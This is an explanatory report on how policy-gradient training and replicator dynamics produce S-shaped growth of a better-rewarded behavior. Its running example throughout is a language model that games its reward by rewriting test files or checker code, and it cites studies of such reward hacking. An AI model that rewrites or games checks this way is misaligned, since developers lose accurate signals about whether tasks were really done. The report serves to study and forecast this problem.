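# Softmax policy gradient, replicator dynamics and the S-shaped takeover of a better-rewarded behavior

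## Behaviors, shares and rewards in policy-gradient training

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a scoring procedure gives it a number called the reward, and an update makes high-reward outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, once a model can already write fluent text, and they favor tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or coding problems with tests. On many of these tasks, the model starts with more than one way of responding. If one way earns more reward than the others, training shifts probability toward it, and a graph of its frequency over the course of training tends to look like a stretched S, with a long flat start, a steep middle and a slow approach to the top.

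Biologists draw similar graphs for gene variants that spread because their carriers leave more offspring. Evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through populations, has a standard model of this process called the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to its current size and to how far its payoff exceeds the average. With two strategies and a fixed difference in payoff, the solution is the logistic curve. Researchers have often applied this equation to reinforcement learning. It describes some learning rules exactly but is wrong for the most common one, and the error is largest when the better-rewarded behavior starts out rare.

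### A model with a shortcut

Suppose a model writes code for tasks that each come with a file of tests. An answer earns a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. In 99 answers out of 100 the model tries to solve the task, and half of those attempts pass. In the remaining answer it rewrites the test file so that anything passes. This exploit always earns the reward.

This is a case of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a report by Prime Intellect, which runs training for outside developers, attributes reward hacking to the gap between what developers intend and the simpler, measurable signal that has to stand in for it.

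*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment close to this example. The researchers gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the code that checks the answer in another, and let them edit both. Training rewarded any answer that passed the check. The researchers separately recorded whether the answer solved the original puzzle, and counted a hack when the answer passed the check without solving it. In several models whose earlier training examples included a few hacks, the hack rate began near zero and climbed within about a hundred training steps.

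When the hack rate stays flat before rising steeply, someone watching the training run cannot tell from the rate during the flat stretch whether the exploit is harmless background or the start of a takeover. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to forecast the takeover before training starts, defining its onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers hack. They found that the starting rate alone does not determine when onset occurs. Predicting onset from the starting rate also requires the shape of the curve between them, which comes from the learning rule. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, starts from the broader question of why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning.

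### Policies, behaviors and shares

A policy is the model viewed as a set of probabilities, one for each possible answer to a given prompt. A rollout is one answer drawn from the policy. A language model can produce too many distinct answers to track individually, so an analysis groups them into behaviors, which are classes of outputs treated as single options, such as "attempts the task" or "rewrites the tests". A behavior's share, p, is the probability that the current policy produces it. In the example, the exploit's share starts at p0 = 0.01.

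Lumping is an idealization, though sometimes a good one. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) describe a model as a weighted mixture of fixed components, each with its own expected reward, and assume that training changes only those weights. They then built a model to fit this description. It answered as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" the other half, and on one kind of prompt only Alice gave real answers. When they rewarded correct answers on that kind of prompt, the model came to answer almost always as Alice, although the reward never depended on the name.

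In less tidy settings, researchers have to decide where one behavior ends and another begins. Deng and colleagues sort rollouts into correct, hacking and other, and they count a working solution as hacking if the model also supplied a rigged test function. Khalifa and colleagues found that one of their models hacked almost entirely by overriding the check, while another always changed the puzzle's target number. The running example ignores such differences and has only two behaviors. It also gives each behavior a fixed chance of passing, although a real model may well get better at solving tasks while the exploit spreads.

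The reward gap s is the behavior's expected reward minus its rival's. It corresponds to the selection coefficient in biology. The exploit earns 1 and an honest attempt earns 0.5 on average, so s = 0.5.

### Softmax and log-odds

Training does not adjust probabilities directly. Language models, like most systems that choose among discrete options, compute a score for each option, called a logit, and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

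p_i = exp(θ_i) / Σ_j exp(θ_j)

Here θ_i is the logit of option i. The exponential keeps every probability positive and the division makes them add up to one. Adding the same constant to all the logits changes nothing, so only the differences between them matter. With two behaviors there is a single difference, and it equals the log-odds of the exploit:

z = ln(p / (1 − p))

A share of one half has log-odds of zero. The exploit's 1% share corresponds to z = −4.6, and a 99% share to z = +4.6. A real language model assigns logits to single tokens (words or pieces of words), and its weights affect many prompts at once. Using one adjustable number z for the choice between two behaviors is the simplest case in which learning rules produce different results.

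Solving the definition for p gives p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and the derivative of that expression with respect to z is p(1 − p). By the chain rule, whatever moves the log-odds moves the share at the rate

dp/dt = p(1 − p) · dz/dt

Time t is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate, the constant that sets the size of each step. The formula treats the steps as small enough to approximate continuous change. It involves no assumption about the learning rule.

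| Share p | Log-odds z | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −6.9 | 0.001 |
| 1% | −4.6 | 0.0099 |
| 10% | −2.2 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% | +2.2 | 0.09 |
| 99% | +4.6 | 0.0099 |

Suppose the log-odds of the exploit rise by a steady 0.1 per step. The first step raises its share from 1% to 1.1%. After 46 steps the share is about 50%, and the next step adds about 2.5 percentage points. The share can therefore stay nearly flat and then rise quickly without a sudden event in training, such as a discovery or a change in the reward.

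Prime Intellect's measurements show signs of the same factor, p(1 − p). Its researchers secretly rewarded small models for using the word "silver" and recorded how much that reward varied among answers in the same group. The variance peaked when between 34% and 58% of answers contained the word. This is close to the expected peak at one half, since a yes-or-no quantity with probability p has variance p(1 − p).

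The factor p(1 − p) also makes an S-shaped graph, on its own, weak evidence about the learning rule, because many different rules produce one. The rules differ in how dz/dt changes as the share grows, so from here on this report compares them by their dz/dt.

### The policy gradient, sampled and expected

A policy-gradient method climbs the slope of expected reward: it changes the model's parameters in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, set out the loop as laboratories run it on language models. The policy produces several answers to a prompt, a checker scores them, the training program compares each score with the group's average, and an update then raises the probability of answers that scored above average and lowers that of answers that scored below. Leaving aside refinements such as rescaling the scores, one sampled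 answer a contributes

Δθ = η · (r − b) · ∇ ln π(a)

where η is the learning rate, r the reward, b the average reward and π(a) the probability of the answer under the policy. The difference r − b is the advantage. The last factor is the gradient of the answer's log-probability, the direction in which the parameters have to move to make that answer more likely. This sampled form of the method goes by the name REINFORCE.

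In the running example the average reward at the start is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505. With z as the only parameter, the log-probability of the exploit has slope 1 − p = 0.99, and the log-probability of an honest attempt has slope −p = −0.01. Three things can happen:

| Sampled answer | Frequency | Advantage | Push on z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 1% | +0.495 | +0.490 |
| Honest attempt, passes | 49.5% | +0.495 | −0.00495 |
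| Honest attempt, fails | 49.5% | −0.505 | +0.00505 |

An exploit changes the log-odds about a hundred times as much as an honest attempt does, but it appears in only one answer out of a hundred. The effects of the honest attempts nearly cancel. The expected update, which is the sum of all these changes weighted by their frequencies, is 0.00495.

The same number comes out of a shorter calculation. Expected reward in the example is J = 0.5 + s·p, and its slope with respect to z is s·p(1 − p) = 0.5 × 0.0099 = 0.00495. For any number of options, Barzdukas and colleagues derive the matching formula for separate logits: the logit of option i moves at the rate p_i(f_i − f̄), where f_i is that option's expected reward and f̄ the average over the policy. (Two separate logits would move apart at twice the speed of the single parameter z. That rescales time and leaves the shape of the curve alone,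 so a single free z serves for all comparisons between two behaviors.)

Real training follows sampled updates rather than the expected update, and the difference matters when a behavior is rare. Deng and colleagues' default training step uses 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each. If the exploit had a share of 1% on every prompt, a batch of 256 answers would contain two or three exploits on average, and about one batch in thirteen would contain none. This sampling noise alone can make runs with identical settings drift apart, and in Deng and colleagues' experiments repeated runs reached their onsets at different steps. A mean-field approximation drops the noise and describes training by its expected update. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi point out that analyses based on replicator dynamics often rely on this approximation. It predicts a single curve for each starting share, but real runs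 scatter around that curve, sometimes widely.

### When is the curve logistic?

The logistic curve is the S-curve whose log-odds, z, rise linearly with time. A share p that starts strictly between zero and one follows it if and only if dz/dt is a positive constant. The midpoint, t50, is the time at which p reaches one half and z reaches zero. The slope of p at the midpoint is a quarter of dz/dt, since p(1 − p) is 0.25 there. The question is which learning rules produce a constant dz/dt from a fixed reward gap and, for the other rules, how the starting share and the reward gap affect the midpoint and the slope.

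For one family of rules, dz/dt = s. This family includes multiplicative weights, which multiplies each option's probability by the exponential of its reward and rescales the results to add up to one. It also includes the natural policy gradient, which measures the length of a step by the change in the probabilities instead of the change in the logits. Cross's learning rule, an older model of learning from reward, satisfies the same equation on average. All of these rules obey the replicator equation, and with two behaviors and a fixed gap they give a logistic curve.

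The ordinary softmax policy gradient does not follow the replicator equation. As the worked example showed, its expected update is dz/dt = s·p(1 − p), which is tiny while the behavior is rare. At a share of 1%, the exploit's log-odds rise at 0.005 per unit of time, a hundredth of the rate under the replicator equation (0.5). At a share of 50%, the ratio is a quarter. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) identifies the extra factor of the probability in the softmax update and warns that an option with little probability can be very slow to recover, even after it has become the best one.

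The policy gradient and the replicator equation are easy to confuse because both contain the expression p_i(f_i − f̄). In the policy gradient it is the speed of a logit, but in the replicator equation it is the speed of a probability. Converting the logit's motion into a change of probability brings in the factor p(1 − p) a second time. In *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024) observe that the two updates have the same form and infer that each learning agent can be viewed as an evolving population. Barzdukas and colleagues correctly state that the softmax gradient resembles the replicator equation without quite recovering it, and that the natural gradient does recover it.

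Policy gradient therefore follows replicator dynamics only in its natural version. Assuming that the ordinary version does too gives a bad estimate of the midpoint. If the exploit started at 0.1% of answers instead of 1%, a logistic curve would reach its midpoint about 2.3/s units of time later, making the wait about 50% longer. Under the ordinary softmax gradient, the wait would grow roughly tenfold. GRPO, a widely used variant that divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in its group, follows a different curve from either. Rad and colleagues liken GRPO to natural selection, but when one behavior always earns the reward and the other never does, their equation raises p(1 − p) to the power 3/2, compared with 1 in the logistic equation.

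## The replicator equation and its logistic curve

Suppose a policy has K behaviors, with shares p_1 to p_K that add up to one and expected rewards f_1 to f_K. The replicator equation is

dp_i/dt = p_i(f_i − f̄), with f̄ = Σ_j p_j f_j

Here f̄ is the policy's expected reward. Dividing both sides by p_i gives the share's relative growth rate, f_i − f̄. A behavior that earns 0.2 more than the average therefore grows at a rate of 20% per unit of time, whether its share is 1% or 40%. The shares still sum to one because the gains of the behaviors above the average match the losses of those below it. Raising every reward by the same amount doesn't affect the growth rates, since f̄ rises by that amount too.

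Under the replicator equation, a behavior with a share of zero stays at zero. Rad and colleagues find the same result in their model of GRPO, and infer that this kind of training can reweight a model's existing ways of reasoning but cannot reliably add new ones.

### Origins in biology

The case of two types is half a century older than the general equation. Haldane (1924), in *A Mathematical Theory of Natural and Artificial Selection*, considered two types, A and B, that do not interbreed. For every A that survives to reproduce, 1 − k of the B's do, so each generation multiplies the ratio of A to B by 1/(1 − k). If k is small and the two types start out equally common, the proportion of B after n generations is about

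y = 1/(1 + exp(kn))

This is a falling logistic curve. Haldane noted that the proportion drops slowly at first, then rapidly, then slowly again, and that the time any given change takes varies inversely with k. With k = 0.001, type A takes 9,184 generations to go from 1% to 99%, and the smooth formula's result is within a few generations of that number.

Sexual inheritance distorts the curve. When Haldane let the types interbreed and made one character dominant over the other, the same change took 16,582 generations. A favored recessive character spread very slowly while it was rare, because most copies of a rare recessive gene are in carriers who do not show the character, and selection does not act on those copies. The log-odds of such a gene rise at a rate proportional to the gene's own frequency. Under the ordinary softmax policy gradient, the log-odds of a rare behavior likewise rise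 at a rate proportional to the behavior's own probability.

The statistician R. A. Fisher had already used the simpler rule in 1922. *Fisher’s historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* (Charlesworth, 2022) gives it in modern notation. The ratio p/q of two gene variants is multiplied by a constant r each generation, so p changes by about αpq per generation, where α = ln r. By 1930 Fisher preferred to work with the log-odds, ln(p/q).

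Taylor and Jonker (1978) introduced the version for any number of strategies in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*. They let the number of individuals using each strategy grow exponentially at its own rate r_i. A strategy's share is its number divided by the total, and differentiating that fraction shows that the share changes at a rate equal to the share times (r_i − r̄), where r̄ is the average growth rate. Setting r_i equal to the strategy's payoff gives the equation above. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, date the equation's name to 1983 and note that the equation itself had appeared earlier in population genetics and in work on chemical networks.

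Taylor and Jonker allowed a strategy's share to mean either the fraction of players who always use it or how often players who randomize choose it. A language model that samples its answers fits the second meaning, so the mathematics does not require a population. Hofbauer and Sigmund add the condition that the shares must belong to an infinitely large population or be expected values. For a training run, using expected values amounts to the mean-field approximation. A separate proof is needed to show that a learning rule moves the shares according to the replicator equation. Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025), in *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics*, trace the first such link between a learning rule and the equation, for Cross's learning rule, to the late 1990s.

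### Log-ratios and the exact solution

Every share in the equation depends on every other through f̄, which makes it look hard to solve. In the ratio of two shares, however, f̄ cancels:

d/dt ln(p_i/p_j) = (f_i − f̄) − (f_j − f̄) = f_i − f_j

The log-ratio of two behaviors changes at a rate equal to the difference between their rewards, whatever the remaining behaviors do. If the rewards are fixed, each log-ratio moves in a straight line. Together with the requirement that the shares add up to one, this gives the full solution:

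p_i(t) = p_i(0)·exp(f_i t) / Σ_j p_j(0)·exp(f_j t)

The right-hand side is a softmax with logits ln p_i(0) + f_i t. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) gives a short proof in the other direction, starting from shares of the form exp(v_i − G) and letting each v_i grow at the rate f_i. G must then grow at the rate f̄ to keep the shares summing to one, which gives the replicator equation.

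The proof also shows that a softmax policy obeys the replicator equation if each logit rises at a rate equal to that option's reward, plus or minus a constant shared by all the logits. The ordinary policy gradient doesn't meet this condition because it also multiplies each logit's rate of change by p_i.

### Midpoint, slope and width

With two behaviors, f̄ = p·f_1 + (1 − p)·f_2, so the first behavior's advantage over the average is f_1 − f̄ = (1 − p)·s. The replicator equation becomes

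dp/dt = s·p(1 − p)

This means dz/dt = s. For a fixed gap the log-odds are z(t) = z(0) + s·t, and converting back to a share gives the logistic curve:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p0)/p0)·exp(−s·t))

Setting z to zero gives the midpoint:

t50 = ln((1 − p0)/p0) / s

When the share reaches 50%, it grows at s/4 per unit of time, where s is the reward gap. The log-odds rise at a constant rate s, from −ln 9 at a share of 10% to +ln 9 at 90%, so that climb takes 2·ln 9/s, or about 4.39/s. The starting share affects only when the curve reaches its midpoint, because the slope there and the time from 10% to 90% depend only on the reward gap.

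With a learning rate of 0.2, the running example's gap of 0.5 raises the log-odds by 0.1 per training step.

| Starting share | Step at 10% | Midpoint | Step at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24 | 46 | 68 |
| 0.1% | 47 | 69 | 91 |
| 0.01% | 70 | 92 | 114 |

Each tenfold reduction in the starting share delays the takeover by ln 10/0.1, or about 23 steps, and leaves the rest of the curve as it was. An exploit that began at one answer in a million would still reach one half at about step 138. Halving the reward gap does something different: it doubles every number in the table, so the curve stretches as well as shifting. (These are curves for a single prompt. An average over prompts with different starting shares need not be logistic.)

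Because the log-odds follow a straight line, two early measurements are in principle enough to forecast the takeover. If an exploit's share rises from 1% to 2% in seven steps, its log-odds have risen by 0.7, which implies a gap of 0.1 per step and a midpoint about 39 steps after the second measurement. But the two measurements may be too noisy to rely on. In a batch of 256 answers, the expected number of exploits rises only from about three to five, and chance alone can easily produce a difference of that size.

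The curve depends on the difference between the rewards, not their ratio. Rewards of 1 and 0.5 produce the same curve as rewards of 0.6 and 0.1, although the first pair has a ratio of 2 and the second a ratio of 6. Biologists measuring fitness have sometimes reported the ratio instead of the difference. In *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, Chevin (2010) reviewed nine articles that measured fitness in continuously growing populations. Six gave only ratios of growth rates, from which a reader cannot calculate the selection coefficient.

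Ratios do matter when change comes in separate steps. In Taylor and Jonker's version for discrete generations, the new share is p_i(1 + f_i)/(1 + f̄), so the odds grow by the factor (1 + f_1)/(1 + f_2) per generation. With the example's rewards scaled by the learning rate, this factor is 1.2/1.1, so the log-odds rise by 0.087 per step instead of 0.1, and the midpoint moves from step 46 to about step 53. The points still lie on a logistic curve, and the two versions converge as the learning rate shrinks.

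### When the reward gap changes

If the gap varies over time, the log-odds equal their starting value plus everything the gap has contributed so far:

z(t) = z(0) + ∫₀ᵗ s(u) du

*How to explore replicator equations?* (2008) gives the corresponding solution for any number of types. Each initial share is multiplied by the exponential of its type's accumulated growth rate, and the results are then rescaled to sum to one. Growth rates affect the shares only through their accumulated totals, so a gap of 0.2 for ten steps followed by no gap for ten steps has the same effect as a steady gap of 0.1 for twenty steps.

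Suppose the pass rate of honest attempts climbs steadily from 50% to 90% over the first 50 steps and then stays there. The exploit's per-step advantage shrinks from 0.1 to 0.02. By step 50 its log-odds have risen by 3, to −1.6, a share of 17%. At 0.02 per step, reaching a 50% share takes another 80 steps, so the midpoint falls near step 130 instead of step 46. Learning the real task faster delays the takeover considerably but does not prevent it, as long as honest attempts sometimes fail and the exploit never does.

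Random variation in the gap also accumulates. *Predicting population genetic change in an autocorrelated random environment* applies the integral formula to an automated experiment on populations in fluctuating conditions. In the simplest case, the average log-odds rise at a rate equal to the average selection coefficient, and their variance grows in proportion to time, so populations that start out identical diverge even if no single fluctuation is large.

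If the gap changes sign, growth reverses. Suppose the developers notice the exploit at step 60, when its share is 80%, and change the scoring so that rewriting the tests earns nothing. The gap is now −0.5, and the log-odds fall by 0.1 per step. The exploit's share drops to one half at step 74 and is back at 1% by step 120, so undoing the takeover takes as many steps as the takeover did.

Rad and colleagues tested such a reversal by corrupting a checker's verdicts. The reward gap is then the probability that the checker rewards a correct answer minus the probability that it rewards an incorrect one. They trained a small Qwen model on Python tasks at several values of this gap. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose when the gap was positive and fell when it was negative. Because the training used GRPO, the experiment does not test the logistic shape, but the direction of change depends on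 the sign of the gap under GRPO too.

The gap may also depend on the share itself, for instance if a checker gets better at catching an exploit as more examples of it turn up. Suppose s = 0.5 − p. The exploit grows while it is below 50% and shrinks while it is above, so it settles at 50%. If instead s = p − 0.5, the exploit takes over if it starts above 50% and dies out if it starts below. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that when payoffs are linear in the shares, the two-strategy equation allows only these two patterns and the simple takeover, unless both strategies always earn the same.

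### Several rivals and grouped behaviors

Under the replicator equation, lumping many different outputs into one behavior is harmless. Let P be the total share of a class of behaviors, and f_C the average reward within the class, weighted by the members' current shares. Adding up the members' equations gives

dP/dt = P(f_C − f̄)

The class follows the same equation as a single behavior. If its members all earn the same reward, f_C is constant and their relative proportions never change. A thousand variants of the exploit, each starting at 0.001%, grow together like one behavior that starts at 1%, and they reach a combined share of one half at step 46. A single variant starting at 0.001% would not reach one half until step 115. The ordinary softmax policy gradient lacks this property. Rad and colleagues show that under GRPO, the most common of several equally good ways of answering crowds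 out the others.

When the members earn different rewards, the class equation still holds, but f_C changes as the better members displace the worse ones. Taylor and Jonker noticed that a group mixing two strategies could keep its composition only if its fitter members somehow transferred part of their advantage to the others.

Against several rivals, the exploit's log-odds rise at the rate f_1 − f_R, where f_1 is the exploit's reward and f_R is the rivals' average reward. Training raises that average by shifting probability from worse rivals to better ones, so the log-odds rise more and more slowly. The log-odds follow a straight line, and the exploit's share follows a logistic curve, only if all the rivals earn the same reward.

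The effect can be large. For example, honest attempts might be of two kinds, careful ones that pass 90% of the time and careless ones that pass 10% of the time, with each kind starting at 49.5% of all answers. Honest attempts still pass half the time on average, and the exploit still starts at 1% with a gap of 0.5. By step 20, careful attempts make up 93% of all answers, careless ones 4% and the exploit 3%. From then on, the exploit competes almost entirely with careful attempts, and the gap is only 0.1. The exploit reaches one half at about step 195, whereas the formula for t50 gives step 46 when the initial pass rate is used.

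Inequality within the favored class has the opposite effect, because the class's average reward rises as its best member takes over. The class can even shrink before it takes over. For example, if 9% of answers are clumsy exploits that earn 0.3 and 1% are reliable ones that earn 1, exploits average 0.37, less than the 0.5 that honest attempts earn. The total share of exploits falls at first, then recovers once the clumsy ones have mostly disappeared.

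### How fast average reward rises

With fixed rewards, the average reward of the policy changes at the rate

df̄/dt = Σ_i f_i·p_i(f_i − f̄) = Σ_i p_i(f_i − f̄)²

The last expression is the variance of expected reward across behaviors. It cannot be negative, so average reward never falls. With two behaviors, the variance equals s²·p(1 − p), and average reward follows the same S-shaped curve as the share, rising from 0.505 at the start of the running example to nearly 1 at the end. Because the variance depends on the square of the gap s, halving the gap cuts the growth rate of average reward at a given share to a quarter.

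Selection acts only on differences between behaviors. At the start of the example, the rewards of individual answers have a variance of about 0.25, nearly all of it from honest attempts that pass or fail by luck. The variance across the two behaviors is 0.0025. If half the honest attempts are careful and half careless, as in the case above, the variance across behaviors rises to 0.16, because some of what looked like luck is now a difference between careful and careless attempts.

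Fisher drew the same distinction in his fundamental theorem of natural selection, which equates the rate of increase in fitness with the genetic variance in fitness and leaves out variation that offspring do not inherit. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, wrote that it had long been a mystery how Fisher derived the theorem and what exactly he meant by it. Part of the difficulty is that fitness can change for other reasons. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* splits the total change in average fitness into a part due to changing gene frequencies and a part due to changes in the genes' effects. In training, the variance formula covers only the first part. If honest attempts also become more likely to pass, the formula does not include that improvement.

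The second part can be negative and outweigh the first. *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* credits the geneticist Sewall Wright with recognizing that selection can lower average fitness when the fitness of each type depends on how common the types are. Suppose one behavior always earns 0.1 more than its rival, but the rewards of both fall by 0.3 as the better-rewarded behavior goes from absent to universal. The gap stays constant, so it still takes over along a logistic curve, but the average reward ends up 0.2 lower than before.

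## Cross's learning rule and the Börgers–Sarin theorem

Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, proved that Cross's learning rule follows the replicator equation when its steps are small. They offered the result as a non-biological interpretation of evolutionary game theory. The rule, which economists adopted from psychology, adjusts action probabilities directly rather than through logits.

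### From psychology to economics

Psychologists call the tendency to repeat actions that have had good results the law of effect. R. R. Bush and F. Mosteller modeled it mathematically in work published in 1951 and 1955. In their model, a subject chooses each option with some probability, and each outcome moves that probability a fraction of the way toward 1 or toward 0. Cross (1973), in *A Stochastic Learning Model of Economic Behavior*, used this kind of model to describe firms, including a monopolist. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) calls Cross learning "arguably the origin of reinforcement learning", but Bush and Mosteller's work came two decades earlier.

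Suppose the learner chooses option i and receives a reward u between 0 and 1. With a step size α, also between 0 and 1, Cross's rule is

p_i → p_i + αu(1 − p_i)

p_j → p_j − αu·p_j, for every other option j

The share of the chosen option i moves a fraction αu of the way to 1, and every other share shrinks by the same fraction. The shares still add up to 1 because the others together lose αu(1 − p_i), which is what the chosen option gains. The new policy is therefore a weighted average of the old policy and a policy that always chooses i, with weights 1 − αu and αu. The reward has to lie between 0 and 1 to keep both weights in that range.

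Engineers arrived at the same formula in the theory of learning automata, simple devices that adjust their choice probabilities in response to feedback. They call it linear reward-inaction because the probabilities change after a reward but not after a failure. Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, write Cross's version without a separate step size, so the reward itself is the fraction, and identify it with the automaton whose α equals 1.

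Under this rule, any positive reward makes the option that earned it more likely to be chosen again, even if the reward is well below average. An inferior option becomes less likely over time only because other options receive more reinforcement when the learner chooses them.

### One update and its average

With α = 0.2, a single sampled answer in the running example has one of three effects on the exploit's share:

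| Sampled answer | Frequency | Reward | Exploit's new share | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 1% | 1 | 20.8% | +0.198 |
| Honest attempt, passes | 49.5% | 1 | 0.8% | −0.002 |
| Honest attempt, fails | 49.5% | 0 | 1% | 0 |

Weighting the changes by their frequencies gives 0.00198 − 0.00099 = 0.00099. The replicator equation gives the same number, or α·p(f − f̄) = 0.2 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.505) = 0.00099.

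The agreement holds for any number of options. Option i gains when the learner chooses it, which happens with probability p_i, and loses when the learner chooses something else:

E[Δp_i] = p_i · αf_i(1 − p_i) − Σ_{j≠i} p_j · αf_j·p_i

Every term contains α and p_i, so both come out in front:

E[Δp_i] = α·p_i [f_i − p_i·f_i − Σ_{j≠i} p_j·f_j]

The last two terms in the bracket make up the average reward over all the options, including i itself:

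E[Δp_i] = α·p_i(f_i − f̄)

These three lines are exact. The rule is linear in the reward, so the result depends only on expected rewards, and it holds equally for α = 1 and α = 0.001. The ordinary softmax policy gradient doesn't have this property at any step size.

The average reward can therefore be expected to rise with every update, as it does under the replicator equation, unless all the options in use earn the same. Börgers, Morales and Sarin (2004), in *Expedient and Monotone Learning Rules*, asked which learning rules guarantee such improvements in every environment. They found a large variety, including Cross's rule, all related to the replicator dynamics.

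An exact average can still describe a single run poorly. In the table, the exploit's share stays the same or falls in 99 updates out of 100, and in the remaining one it jumps to 20.8%. The replicator equation gives a rise in the exploit's log-odds of αs = 0.1 per update, but the expected change over the three possible outcomes is −0.08. The expected log-odds fall even though the expected share rises, because the rare jump has much less weight in the average log-odds than in the average share. The replicator equation agrees with the expected change in log-odds only when α is small compared with the exploit's share, so that sampling the exploit once doesn't multiply its share many times over.

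### The theorem and why it holds

Börgers and Sarin's theorem covers the limit of small steps. As stated in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), it assumes that rewards lie in the interval from 0 to 1 and that the step size α goes to zero, with time rescaled so that one unit contains 1/α updates. Over any fixed, finite stretch of this rescaled time, the learner's random path then converges to the solution of the replicator equation.

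The original setting is a game between learners, where each learner's rewards depend on the others' current policies. A single learner facing fixed rewards is a simpler case. When it has two behaviors with a fixed gap between their rewards, its limiting path is the logistic curve.

Time has to be sped up as the steps shrink because smaller steps make learning slower. Along the logistic curve, the exploit needs about 9,190 single-answer updates to go from 1% to 50% with α = 0.001, compared with 46 with α = 0.2. In units of 1/α updates, both times are 9.2.

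The convergence follows from the law of large numbers. In a block of N consecutive updates, with N large but αN small, no share can move by more than αN, so the learner's choices are close to independent draws from one fixed policy. The block changes option i's share by αN·p_i(f_i − f̄) on average, with a random error of order α√N. This error is smaller than the average change by a factor of about √N, so for large N the block follows the replicator equation closely.

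A stretch of rescaled time T contains T/α updates. If each update adds an independent error of size α, the errors sum to about α·√(T/α) = √(αT), which goes to zero as α does. An early error also affects every later update, because a share grows in proportion to its size. Over a fixed time T, however, the replicator equation can magnify a small error only by a bounded factor, so the total still goes to zero. Without a limit on T there is no such bound, which is why the theorem requires a finite horizon.

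Bloembergen and colleagues checked the result by simulation. They ran pairs of Cross learners with α = 0.001 in three standard two-player games, starting from several policies, and plotted the learners' paths over those predicted by the replicator equation. The paths matched closely in all three games.

In one of those games, matching pennies, the replicator path circles forever around a point where both players choose at random. In *Mutation-bias learning*, Bauer, West and colleagues (2026) use rock-paper-scissors to warn that in such games a Cross learner soon drifts off the path, because nothing pulls a displaced policy back to its old orbit. The simulation is consistent with this, since a small enough step can keep a learner near its orbit for any length of time we plot. With a fixed reward gap, all paths lead to the better behavior, and drift is a danger mainly at the start, while that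 behavior is rare.

### When the better behavior dies out

A Cross learner can settle permanently on the worse option. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* notes that the learner's policy stops changing once a probability reaches 0 or 1, and that a run can move toward always choosing the worse option.

Suppose the exploit has a 1% share and α = 0.2. Each honest attempt that passes cuts the exploit's share by a fifth, and about half of honest attempts pass. As long as the learner doesn't sample the exploit, its share falls geometrically, staying at each level for about two attempts on average. The chances of sampling it on all future attempts add up to only 0.01 × 2 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 0.1. So in about 90% of runs the exploit never appears again and its share shrinks toward zero, whereas the replicator equation predicts a complete takeover.

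Smaller steps make this outcome rarer. While the exploit is uncommon, each sampled exploit adds about α to its share and each successful honest attempt removes a fraction α of it. For small steps, the probability that the exploit dies out is close to exp(−c·p0/α), where the constant c solves 1 − exp(−c) = c/2 and equals about 1.59. (The 2 comes from the 50% pass rate of honest attempts.)

| Step size α | Updates to midpoint on the logistic curve | Runs in which the exploit dies out |
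|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 46 | more than 90% |
| 0.01 | 919 | about 20% |
| 0.001 | 9,190 | fewer than one in a million |

The important quantity is the ratio p0/α, which is roughly the number of sampled exploits needed to add p0, the starting share, to the behavior's probability. A step size that is safe for a behavior starting at 1% may be far too large for one starting at 0.01%.

Averaging over batches has much the same effect as taking smaller steps. If the learner applies Cross's rule to 256 answers at once and averages the changes, one update with a step size of 0.2 behaves like 256 single updates with α = 0.0008. An exploit that starts at 1% then practically never dies out, and its midpoint typically falls within about four steps of step 46. At a starting share of 0.1%, the replicator equation predicts the same takeover 23 steps later, but under the sampled rule the exploit dies out in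 about one run in eight, and the midpoint varies much more in the remaining runs.

Ianni (2012), in *Learning Strict Nash Equilibria through Reinforcement*, treats this as a basic defect. Suppose players have almost learned a combination of choices from which each of them would lose by deviating alone. They ought to finish learning it, but under Cross's rule they may not. Ianni attributes this to the constant step size, which keeps the noise from dying down, so over a long enough period the process can end up somewhere quite different from its short-run approximation. Ianni cites simulations by Izquierdo, Izquierdo and colleagues (2007), in *Transient and asymptotic dynamics of reinforcement learning in games*, as support.

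Ianni studies an alternative rule, due to Erev and Roth, whose steps shrink with experience. The rule can be described with an urn that holds balls of a different color for each option. The learner draws a ball, takes the option of that color, and returns the ball with u more of the same color. As the urn fills up, each reward changes the choice probabilities less. Ianni proves that once this process has run long enough and come close to such a stable combination, it stays near the replicator path for all later time, with a probability as close to one as desired.

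The guarantee makes learning much slower. If the urn starts with 100 balls, one of them for the exploit, its first steps are as large as those of Cross's rule with α = 0.01. On the expected path, the exploit reaches a share of one half after about 29,000 choices, when the urn holds about 19,600 balls, compared with 919 choices under Cross's rule. The urn's expected path passes through the same shares as the replicator path, but at ever longer intervals, so a graph of the share against the number of choices is no longer logistic.

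### Probability matching

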